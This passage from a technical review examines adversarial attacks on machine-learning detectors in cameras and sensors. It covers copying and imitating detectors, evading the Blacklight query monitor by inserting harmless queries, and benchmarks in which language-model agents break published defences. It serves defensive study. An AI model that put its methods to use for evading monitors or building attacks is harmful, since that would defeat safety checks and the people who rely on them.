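Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, then tested what an attacker could do with the copy. They took the network and the matrix from a Mac and built a stand-in database from 20,580 photos of dogs. They used the gradient to alter 10,000 unrelated images, and gave 90.8% of them the same hash as one of the dog photos. They always targeted the photo whose hash was already closest, so matching one particular photo might be harder. They could also change the hash of every image they tried. They expect such attacks to remain possible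 whenever the model is on the user's device, because the user can always calculate the gradient.

Apple withdrew the proposal after criticism over privacy and security. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, for a purpose the company hasn't disclosed. Their attack doesn't use the algorithm's design. Working only with pictures of faces, they found several collisions between different-looking images after about 2¹⁶ (65,536) hash calculations. A brute-force search should need about 2⁴⁸, or 4.3 billion times as many. They looked for any two images that matched, which is easier than matching a chosen one. Still, unlimited use of the function was enough to expose a serious weakness, so hiding the design would not have prevented this attack.

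### Imitating the detector from its answers

An attacker who can't copy a detector can send it many inputs, record which ones it flags, and train a surrogate model on the results. Eykholt and colleagues describe an attack on Proofpoint, an email security company that attached its model's scores to the messages it scanned. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent Proofpoint many emails, trained a surrogate on the scores, and used the surrogate to design emails that evaded Proofpoint's model. Researchers at Kaspersky did much the same to their own company's malware detector, even though it returned only a yes or no.

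The evidence for small devices is weaker. In *Enhancing TinyML Security*, Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024) built surrogates of two models by querying them. The surrogate of a digit classifier was 90% accurate, compared with 99.3% for the original. The surrogate of a three-gesture classifier was 69% accurate, compared with 92%. These figures don't show how often each surrogate agreed with the original, including on the original's mistakes, which matters more for whether attacks transfer.

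Shah and colleagues also prepared adversarial examples on a powerful computer and tried them on small devices. Images of digits, with each pixel changed by up to 0.31, fooled the model 67.9% of the time on both the computer and a Raspberry Pi. On an ESP32, a microcontroller with 520 KB of memory, altered gesture readings fooled the model up to 95.8% of the time, the same as on the computer.

They conclude that attacks transfer from large machines to small ones. But they calculated the changes on the original models, not on the surrogates. The experiment therefore shows that a model makes the same mistakes on a smaller computer, as one would expect if the conversion hardly changes it. It doesn't show that a surrogate is good enough to prepare an attack. None of the devices ran a detector, either.

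Converting a model can interfere with an attack when the conversion changes the model's numbers more. In Costa and Pinto's tests, DeepFool examples prepared on a 32-bit model mostly failed against the 8-bit version. Even NeuralHash can give slightly different hashes on different Apple devices, because small rounding differences build up over more than 200 layers. An attacker who runs the final tests on the same product as the target largely avoids this problem.

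The device's response determines how much an attacker learns from each test. If the detector displays its score, the attacker can see whether a small change helped. If it only stops the machine, the attacker learns a single bit, and if it silently drops a frame, the attacker may learn nothing. Hiding the score therefore slows imitation, but it doesn't help if the attacker has already copied the detector from the device's memory.

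### Reading about the method

Researchers usually publish a detector's formulas and training data, and often its code. If a manufacturer uses a published method, an attacker who identifies the method knows what the detector measures, even without the product's exact parameters and threshold. This limited-knowledge attacker can prepare inputs that evade a similar detector trained on public data, then buy a unit and test which ones also evade the shipped detector.

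Even a wrong guess about the detection method can help an attacker, because inputs designed to pass one detector sometimes pass another, as Warren He and colleagues found. But a product may combine several methods or change the preprocessing, in which case the published description is only a starting point.

### The argument that attackers know less than this

Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers grant hypothetical attackers too much knowledge and access. A new defence has to withstand an attacker who knows everything about it and can query it without limit, while a new attack can assume this access. They believe this double standard discourages work on practical defences, and they counted 21 papers on evasion attacks but only four on defences at two major security conferences in 2023.

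One published attack targets software that looks for suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who makes extra record requests to hide an improper one. The attack requires full knowledge of the detection model, which the hospital's IT staff would normally control. Anyone with that much access could probably bypass the detector altogether.

The attacker also needs to know what other staff have requested. In the partial-knowledge version, the attacker knows 30% of the week's records, or about 24,700 requests. A typical doctor sees about 20 patients a day and so would know of perhaps 140 of them. Even with that much knowledge, the attack hid only 25% of the extra requests, down from 100% with full knowledge.

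Eykholt and colleagues add that a model is one part of a larger system. Passwords, logs, query limits and human reviewers can each slow an attacker down, giving the defender time to respond. A detector can be worth having even if an attacker with perfect knowledge could beat it, because many attackers will never get that knowledge.

This argument is strong for a hospital's internal software, which outsiders can't buy or query freely, but much weaker for a doorbell camera. Eykholt and colleagues examined four real incidents and security tests, and in three of them the system let the attacker query the model freely by design. In the fourth, which involved Clearview AI, the server exposed the model. Someone who buys an edge device can query its model freely and may be able to get the model too.

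### Catching an attacker who is still experimenting

Eykholt and colleagues tested Blacklight, a stateful detector that looks for the many nearly identical inputs that an attacker's search for an adversarial input usually sends. Blacklight hashes each query, compares the hash with those of the last 50 queries, and raises an alarm if they match closely enough. The attacker succeeds by fooling the model before the alarm is raised.

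They ran 100 attacks of each type on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model and on one hardened by training on adversarial examples.

| Protected model | Attack | Average queries needed without a monitor | Attacks caught by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Projected gradient descent | 7 | 59 of 100 |
| Ordinary | Square | 63 | 76 of 100 |
| Hardened | Projected gradient descent | 21 | 93 of 100 |
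| Hardened | Square | 72 | 87 of 100 |

The monitor worked better on the hardened model because the attacks took longer. Most of the gradient attacks that succeeded did so in their first round, before the monitor had anything to compare.

The attacker can respond by sending harmless images between the suspicious ones, so that the earlier queries drop out of the monitor's memory. With 35 harmless rounds in each gap, the monitor still caught 75 of 100 gradient attacks on the hardened model. Eykholt and colleagues report that almost every attack succeeded with longer gaps. The attacker has to guess the length of the monitor's memory, and guessing too low triggers the alarm.

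Longer gaps between attack rounds add cost or delay on a paid or rate-limited service, but little delay on a camera. The gradient attack needed about seven rounds on the hardened model, so putting 50 harmless images in each of the six gaps adds 300 queries, which take ten seconds at 30 frames a second.

The monitor is also harder to use with a camera. Blacklight raised no false alarms on 10,000 small photographs, 117,577 pictures of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands, but these were separate images and recordings, whereas neighbouring video frames are nearly identical even when nobody is attacking. A monitor that flags near-copies would probably raise alarms constantly on a camera facing an empty corridor, unless the designer found another way to recognise an attacker's search.

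### Monitoring a unit that the attacker owns

Monitoring does little to stop an attacker who experiments on their own unit. Only the attacker sees a local alert, and if the unit is blocked, they can buy another. The device must be online to alert the manufacturer, and the attacker can disconnect it. An attacker who has copied the detector can also run it without the monitor. The victim's device then receives only the finished input, so its monitor has no earlier attempts to compare it with.

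Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring can only slow an attacker who is actively probing the model, and that an attacker could train a surrogate with ordinary queries and attack it offline. They treat model theft as out of scope.

Monitoring is more useful when the attacker has to experiment on the target itself. A factory may have a custom system that nobody else can buy, or a detector trained on the normal vibrations of one machine. An attacker who bought a copy of that detector could learn its method, but not the values fitted to the factory's machine. In either case, the attacker would need some trial and error on site, where each failed attempt could alert the operator. Eykholt and colleagues note that even attacks designed to avoid alarms trigger a few hundred of them, which should be enough for someone to notice.

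### AI agents that write the attack

Knowing how a detector works used to be of limited use to an attacker without the skill to design an adaptive attack. AI agents are making that skill easier to obtain. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences against adversarial images on their own. The best combination of agents broke 87% of textbook-style defences and 37% of defences from real research code. The best single model reported, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30%.

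An earlier version of the benchmark, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), contains 24 simplified defences from a self-study course and 51 from researchers' own code or independent reimplementations, including some that detect adversarial images and reject them. The agent gets the source code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images, with a set limit on the size of the changes. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. Each attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model.

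Many of the failures had little to do with the strength of the defence. In the earlier version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 research defences. For 20 of the other 40, it never got the code to run as a model that accepted an image and returned an answer. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. A manufacturer can't rely on such coding difficulties to protect a detector for long.

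These scores predate current models. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with models from 2026, and the results page for the earlier version, Nicholas Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have become good at a related task, turning known software flaws into working attacks. In *ExploitGym*, an agent running Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and one running GPT-5.5 on 120. An attacker today could therefore probably do much better than 37%.

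The benchmark leaves out some of the work of attacking an edge device. Its agents received the source code, whereas an attacker with a purchased camera first has to copy or imitate the detector. The agents also changed digital images directly, so their attacks did not have to work through a lens. However, a detector's code is often freely available, and giving the agents the research paper as well did not improve their results.

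### When secrecy helps

Secrecy is a reasonable part of a defence when each target has a different secret and learning it takes risky work on site. It can also buy time if the manufacturer can replace the secret before most attackers learn it. But when every unit contains the same secret, secrecy fails for all of them at once. For example, if copying a detector and designing an attack costs $100,000 and 50,000 identical cameras use that detector, the attack costs $2 per camera, compared with $100,000 per camera if the attacker had to repeat the work for each one.

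The manufacturer may not notice the failure, because someone who copies a detector has no reason to announce it. Ygvar published the NeuralHash code, but a criminal could have kept it private. Until the manufacturer finds out and updates every device, some attacks will pass while the detector still classifies normal inputs correctly and appears to work.

A designer can estimate how much of a detector's protection depends on secrecy by testing it against an attacker who knows nothing about it and then against one who knows everything. The honeypot defence lost nearly all its protection when Bryniarski and colleagues designed an attack specifically for it, so a single leak could disable it on every device that used it. The verifier in *Learning to Verify* catches only a modest share of gradient attacks, but that result is for an attacker who already knows how the verifier works.

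## What can hold against an attacker who knows the detector

Once an attacker has a copy of the detector, the defence can no longer rely on secrecy and depends on how hard the detector is to evade. A detector that is hard to evade is likely to be difficult to build. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector which stops every attack up to a certain size would also solve the older problem of labelling adversarial examples correctly, on which progress has been slow.

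### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

The protected model and its detector can be treated as one system D, which either labels an input or rejects it. D is robust at distance ε on a normal input x with true label y if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either answers y or rejects. A classifier C can't reject inputs, so it is robust at a given distance only if it answers y for every input within that distance.

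Given a system D that is robust at ε, Tramèr builds a classifier C that is robust at ε/2. For an input x̂, C works as follows:

1. If D accepts x̂, return D's label.
2. If D rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that D accepts, and return the label D gives it.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

To see that this works, take a normal input x on which D is robust at ε, and let the attacker move it to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. If D accepts x̂, its label is y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If D rejects x̂, the search can't come back empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and D accepts x. The search may find some other input x′ first, but then

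d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

D accepted x′, and x′ is within ε of x, so D labels x′ as y. C is therefore right in every case. The same logic applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Conversely, a classifier C that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a system D that is robust at ε. D runs C on the input x̂, then searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that C labels differently. If D finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise it returns C's label for x̂.

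If C is robust at ε/2 on an input x, it gives the correct label y to every point within ε/2 of x, so D accepts x and labels it correctly. If an attacker moves x to a point x̂ within ε of x, and D accepts x̂ with the label z, then C must give the label z to every point within ε/2 of x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so C gives it both labels, which is possible only if z = y. The argument needs a midpoint to exist, as it does for the L∞ and L2 distances. In this second construction, D also rejects normal inputs that lie close to a boundary between classes, even if C labels them correctly.

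These searches are too large to run in practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if each can change by up to 4 brightness steps in either direction, there are 9³⁰⁷² images to check, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Following the gradient is faster but may miss an adversarial input.

The theorem therefore doesn't rule detection out, and it even allows a detector to be as robust as a classifier against changes twice as large. But it does give reason to doubt strong claims. The first construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, only enormous computing power, and nobody knows how to build a much more robust classifier with computing power alone. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples already get every altered CIFAR-10 training image right but fail on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data. A detector with excellent results thus implies a breakthrough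 in robust classification, though its designers never mention one.

### Fourteen published claims

Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors. Where designers hadn't reported the combined accuracy, he used the cautious estimate

accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + model's error on normal inputs)

and compared it with the accuracy of the best known classifier at half the distance. For 12 of the 14, the detector's claim implied a better classifier than any that existed. The table shows four detectors from earlier sections and one other, by Miller and colleagues.

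| Detector | Images | Limit ε | Claimed accuracy with detection, at least | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (L2) | 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20 steps (L∞) | 81% | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 (L2) | 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 steps (L∞) | 66% | 79% |

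Many of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr read their results as claims about every attack within the limit, which some may not have meant to make. One claim was that a detector for MNIST digits worked well against changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. That is impossible, because an attacker allowed changes that large can swap one digit for another.

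The last row shows that a claim can pass this check and still be false. The claim for Roth's detector implied nothing extraordinary, but two teams broke the detector.

Proven results fit the theorem closely. In 2020 a classifier reached a proven accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4 steps, and a later system with a detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8 steps.

The proof doesn't cover adversarial patches, because patch size doesn't behave like a distance. If you put one small patch in the top left corner of an image and then another in the bottom right, each step changes one small square, but no small square contains both changes. The inequality in the proof therefore fails.

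### Training the detector on adaptive attacks

One remedy is to train the detector on the attacks that beat it. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, started with detectors that caught almost every ordinary projected gradient descent example. Selective and orthogonal attacks, which target both the model and the detector, still had average success rates between 84% and 99% at a 5% false positive rate (SR@5). They then trained the detectors for 20 more passes through the data, generating new orthogonal attacks against the current detector for every batch. SR@5 fell to between 0% and 2%.

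On CIFAR-10, four of the six detectors stopped every attack of up to 16 steps. Subtracting the 5% false positives and the classifiers' own errors of 6% to 7% leaves an accuracy of 88% to 89%. By Tramèr's check, this implies that a classifier exists with the same accuracy at 8 steps. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison was 79% accurate at 4 steps and 59% at 10.

The paper's results also suggest that the test attacks were too weak. The attacks generally succeeded less often when Lapid and colleagues allowed larger changes, and up to 17% succeeded under some smaller limits. The best possible attack would not do worse with a larger limit, because an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 16 levels may also change it by less. The attack moved in steps of 0.03, almost half of the total change of 0.063 it was allowed, which leaves little room for fine adjustment. After training, the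 attacker's loss stopped falling within a few steps. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness, but hidden gradients can have the same effect, and all of the test attacks relied on gradients.

Hosseini and colleagues tried much the same thing with a detector that uses a model's logits, and it failed. They retrained it 25 times, each time on 1,000 new adaptive examples and 1,000 normal images. At a 5% false positive rate, the final version caught 83.1% of the attacks that only imitate normal logits, but just 2.9% of new attacks aimed at the detector itself. Its input was only 20 numbers, the scores for ten classes with and without noise, whereas the 2024 detectors used the whole image, which may explain part of the difference. But the verifier in *Learning to Verify* also uses the whole image and trains on joint attacks, and it still missed most of them. I expect a stronger attack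 would close much of the gap, though nobody seems to have tried one on the 2024 detectors.

*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* tests what happens when attacker and defender repeatedly adapt to each other. In up to five rounds, the researchers made patches against the most recently trained version of YOLOv10 and then trained the model on them. They hardened the object-finding model itself instead of a separate detector of adversarial inputs. Its average precision on clean images stayed at 58% to 59% after training. Plain grey squares reduced it to 52% by covering part of each person. In the simplest setting, with one new patch per round, adversarial patches reduced it by another 10 points on average across all pairings of models and patches.

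Models trained only on the newest patches got worse at handling earlier ones, so the researchers had to keep the old patches in the training set. This helped the models, but patches from later rounds tended to work better against 21 other YOLO models without this training. It is unknown whether repeated rounds of new patches and retraining ever reach a stable point. Each new patch took about 3.5 hours to make on one graphics card, while the manufacturer has to retrain the model and update every device to respond.

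A hardened model is no larger than the original, so it needs no extra memory or computation on the device. Separate detectors like those of Lapid and colleagues, however, are as large as the classifiers they protect. A ResNet-50 has about 23.6 million parameters, or about 24 MB at one byte each. A Jetson has enough memory for both a classifier and a detector of that size, but a microcontroller can't hold even the classifier.

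### Patches that provably raise an alarm

Some patch detectors have guarantees that are proven to hold even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. *CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes two kinds. Certified detection means that any patch that changes the label of a given image also triggers an alarm. Certified recovery means that the system returns the same label no matter what the patch is.

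The usual method covers parts of the image. According to *PatchGuard++* (2021), a clean image generally keeps its label when part of it is covered, while a patched image often doesn't. In the simplest version, the designer chooses square masks so that any patch of the permitted size fits completely under at least one. The device runs the model on the whole image and once with each mask, and raises an alarm if any label differs.

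To prove this, suppose the model labels a clean image y, both unmasked and under every mask. The attacker then adds a patch. One of the masks covers the whole patch, so that masked copy is identical to the clean image under the same mask, and the model still labels it y. If the patch has changed the label of the unmasked image, the two labels differ and the device raises an alarm. The attacker can't optimise the patch against the covered copy because none of the patch's pixels are left in it.

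The guarantee holds only if the patch fits under a mask. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) gives the usual patch size as 2% to 2.4% of the image. *PatchCensor* (2021) notes that the patch can be any shape that fits inside the rectangle the designer planned for. If a traffic sign 60 centimetres wide fills the image, a 2.4% patch is about 9 centimetres across. The guarantee doesn't cover a larger sticker, or a second one on the other side of the sign.

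Traffic signs are also a hard case because a mask over the centre of a speed limit sign hides the digits, and without them a 30 looks like an 80. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser, an existing method for certified recovery that covers the image with two masks at a time. It uses 36 masks, which makes 666 combinations, and certifies an image only if the model is right for all of them. With ordinary models, it certified 1.7% to 4.8% of the signs. For one model, each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59% of signs, so the simple alarm described above would go off for more than half of all normal signs.

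Saxena and colleagues trained the models on signs covered by the same masks, so that they learned to use whatever remained visible. The share of certified signs rose to 53.5% for a small network and 60% for a ResNet-50. The remaining 40% for the ResNet-50 may still be safe in practice, but without a guarantee. With the defence, the ResNet-50 correctly classified 85.7% of signs with digital patches, up from 74.6% without the masked training. Those patches targeted the undefended model, so only the certified figure covers an attacker who knows the defence.

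The guarantee is slow to compute. Checking one image with 36 masks takes 37 runs of the model, or 0.74 seconds if each takes 20 milliseconds. Recovery can take up to 666 runs, or 13 seconds. Detecting two patches would require masks for every pair of positions, or 666 combinations even just to raise an alarm, and three patches would require 8,436. *ScaleCert* (2021) saves time by first finding suspicious regions and trying only the masks that overlap them.

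For object-finding models, *DetectorGuard* (2021) gives a proof against patches that hide objects. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, it raised YOLOv3's average precision under a standard attack from 32% to 69%, while NutNet and PAD, which have no proof, reached 87%. These attacks weren't adaptive, so the comparison shows how much precision is lost by choosing the defense with a proof, but gives little evidence of how much the proof helps against attackers who know the defense.

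Another limitation is that researchers certify clean test images whose labels they know, while a device in use may receive an image that already contains a patch. A certificate for the clean version doesn't help if the device never receives that version. *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify the image the device actually receives. For two patch sizes on ImageNet, it certified 8.2 and 3.5 percentage points more of the patched images than an earlier method did, and it was about 10 points more accurate on clean images.

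### Randomness, and keys that differ between units

A designer might hope to keep the attacker guessing by adding fresh randomness to each check, for example by choosing the type of noise or the test at random. Call the random choice r and the resulting score gᵣ. The attacker doesn't need to guess r, because it is enough to minimise the average

E[L(F(x′), k) + λ · gᵣ(x′)]

over many values of r. In each step the attacker tries m random values and averages the gradients. The error in that average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so 100 tries make the direction ten times as precise as one. Hosseini and colleagues needed only 10 noisy copies per step against a detector that used 256. The detector's own averaging worked against it. A designer averages 256 copies to get a steady score with few false alarms, but a steady score is also a predictable one.

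Randomness helps against an attack that must work many times in a row. Suppose the detector picks one of ten tests at random for each frame, and the attacker's input passes nine of them. The input gets through 90% of the time on one frame, but only 4% of the time on 30 in a row. An input that passes all ten tests always gets through. If no such input exists, the device could catch the attack at once by running all ten tests on every frame, so the benefit of choosing one at random is that it saves computing time.

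A secret key stays fixed in each unit but varies between units, so an attacker who has bought one camera knows the detector in that camera but not the one in the target. Suppose each unit uses its key to choose 20 of the 51 image statistics in *FeatureLens*, which gives about 78 trillion possible detectors. An attacker who keeps all 51 statistics normal still passes every one of them, just as they would pass a single detector that checked all 51. Keys therefore force the attacker to satisfy all the possible detectors, and how hard that is depends on what those detectors measure.

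The existing evidence on this isn't encouraging. In Warren He and colleagues' tests, inputs designed to pass two detectors usually passed an unrelated third, and detectors that differ only in a key would be more alike than those three. An attacker could also buy several units and look for an input that passes all their detectors. Keys add little computation on the device because the detector stays the same size, but the manufacturer has to set and test a threshold for each version.

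### Sensors that test their surroundings

Active sensors, such as lidar, radar, ultrasonic rangefinders and many wheel-speed sensors, send out energy and measure what comes back. The PyCRA method, first published in 2015, switches off such a sensor's transmissions at random times, and this timing is a secret that lasts only a moment. The object being measured only reflects, so its signal should stop when the transmissions do, and any signal that still arrives comes from another source.

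Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, write the outgoing signal as

B(t) = u(t) · A(t)

where A is the normal signal and u switches randomly between 1 and 0. An attacker who knows the method will try to stop transmitting when the sensor does, but has to notice the silence first, and no transmitter stops instantly. The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade. In one example it took 35 milliseconds and the attacker's took 2. The software therefore predicts how the sensor's signal should fade, and raises the alarm if the average squared residual during the silence is above a threshold.

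The researchers built a wheel-speed sensor of this kind and attacked it with a second coil. For reliable detection, the attacker's signal had to linger for 500 to 700 microseconds when the sensor took 10,000 samples a second, but only 100 to 200 microseconds at 30,000 samples a second. The signal from commercial coils strong enough for the attack takes well over 200 microseconds to fade. The calculations ran on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller, so this defense suits even very small devices, although the sensor needs extra hardware and loses a few milliseconds of measurement with each check.

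Shin, Son and colleagues found in *Sampling Race* that PyCRA is vulnerable because its only secret is when the emitted signal changes. A digital sensor reads the incoming signal only at its sampling moments, which are 100 microseconds apart at 10,000 samples a second. An attacker who samples faster can notice that the emitted signal has stopped and stop transmitting before the sensor's next sample. This works only if the attacker's hardware can switch off quickly enough. A coil is too slow, but a laser can switch off in nanoseconds, so the result for wheel sensors may not carry over to lidar.

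Shoukry and colleagues proposed making the sensor's signal fainter, so that an attacker takes longer to notice when it goes silent. By their analysis, halving the amplitude means the attacker needs four times as long for the same chance of noticing. A better receiver or a position closer to the sensor shortens that time.

Probing also can't verify that an object is what it seems, whatever the sampling rate. It only checks that the echo comes from a real object. An adversarial patch would pass this check because it is a real object that reflects light normally. Cameras usually can't run the check because they don't send out a signal.

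### A second check on a server

A device can also send some of its inputs to a server that runs another detector. An attacker who buys the device doesn't get a copy of that detector, and the manufacturer can replace it without updating the devices.

A server can run detectors that are far too slow for the device, such as PAD, which held up best in the adaptive tests by Zheng and colleagues. If one server checked a frame every 30 seconds, it would have about a 7% chance of checking any frame from a two-second attack. A patch stuck to a wall for an hour would be checked 120 times. Because PAD often mistakes people for patches, someone would have to review the alarms.

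The device should send the server randomly chosen frames, not only those its own detector flags, because an attack designed to pass that detector would otherwise never reach the server. Sending one uncompressed five-megapixel frame every 30 seconds takes under 0.2 MB a second. The remaining problems are delay, jamming and privacy, which led designers to put detection on the device. If the device visibly reacts to the server's result, an attacker can also start learning how the server's detector behaves.

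### Limiting the harm without an alarm

An attack that evades every detector doesn't trigger a fallback mode, so any safeguard meant to limit its harm has to be active all the time.

The water tank from the earlier experiments overflows at 1.1 metres if an attacker makes the level sensor read too low. A mechanical float valve that shuts the inlet at 1 metre would prevent this regardless of the sensor reading. A delivery robot that always drives at half speed needs a quarter of the braking distance and hits with a quarter of the energy, but every delivery takes twice as long, even when nobody attacks it. Some limits interfere less with normal operation because they apply in only one direction. For example, a car could let a traffic sign lower its speed but require a matching map entry before a sign can raise it. An attacker could still slow the car down, just as an attacker can trigger alarms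 on purpose.

The safe response to an alarm isn't always obvious. In a simulation by Shoukry and colleagues, a car braked on ice while an attacker made one rear wheel's sensor report too low a speed. The anti-lock brakes reacted to the false reading, and the car skidded off the road. Switching off the anti-lock system after an alarm would stop it from acting on the false reading, but would also take away the help a driver most needs on ice.

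A better response is to recover the true reading. The signal from a wheel sensor has one main frequency, which gives the wheel's speed. Under attack there may be two, say 50 and 120 hertz. When the sensor stops emitting, only the true frequency fades as the software predicts, so the software can discard the false one and use the other. In more than 90 experiments, this usually worked if the attacker's signal took 10 to 15 milliseconds to fade. Detection works with much shorter fade times, so an attacker whose signal fades faster could set off the alarm and still leave the car without a reliable speed.

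### What each remedy asks of the attacker and the device

| Remedy | What the attacker must now do | What the device pays |
|---|---|---|
| Training on adaptive attacks | Run a stronger or different search, possibly with larger changes | Nothing extra for a hardened model, or a second network for a separate detector, plus regular updates |
| Certified patch detection | Use a patch larger than planned for, use several, or pick an image without a certificate | 37 model runs per image in the example, or up to 666 to recover the label |
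| Fresh randomness | Average over the random choices | Little for one random test, much more if it averages many copies |
| Keys that differ between units | Find an input that passes the whole family of detectors | Almost nothing, but the manufacturer must test each version |
| Random probing | Notice the silence and stop before the next sample, or use a real object | Extra sensor hardware and short gaps in measurement |
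| Second check on a server | Pass a detector that is hard to copy, finish quickly, or block the connection | Bandwidth, privacy and a late answer |
| Permanent limits on actions | Settle for the harm that the limits still allow | Slower or less capable operation every day |
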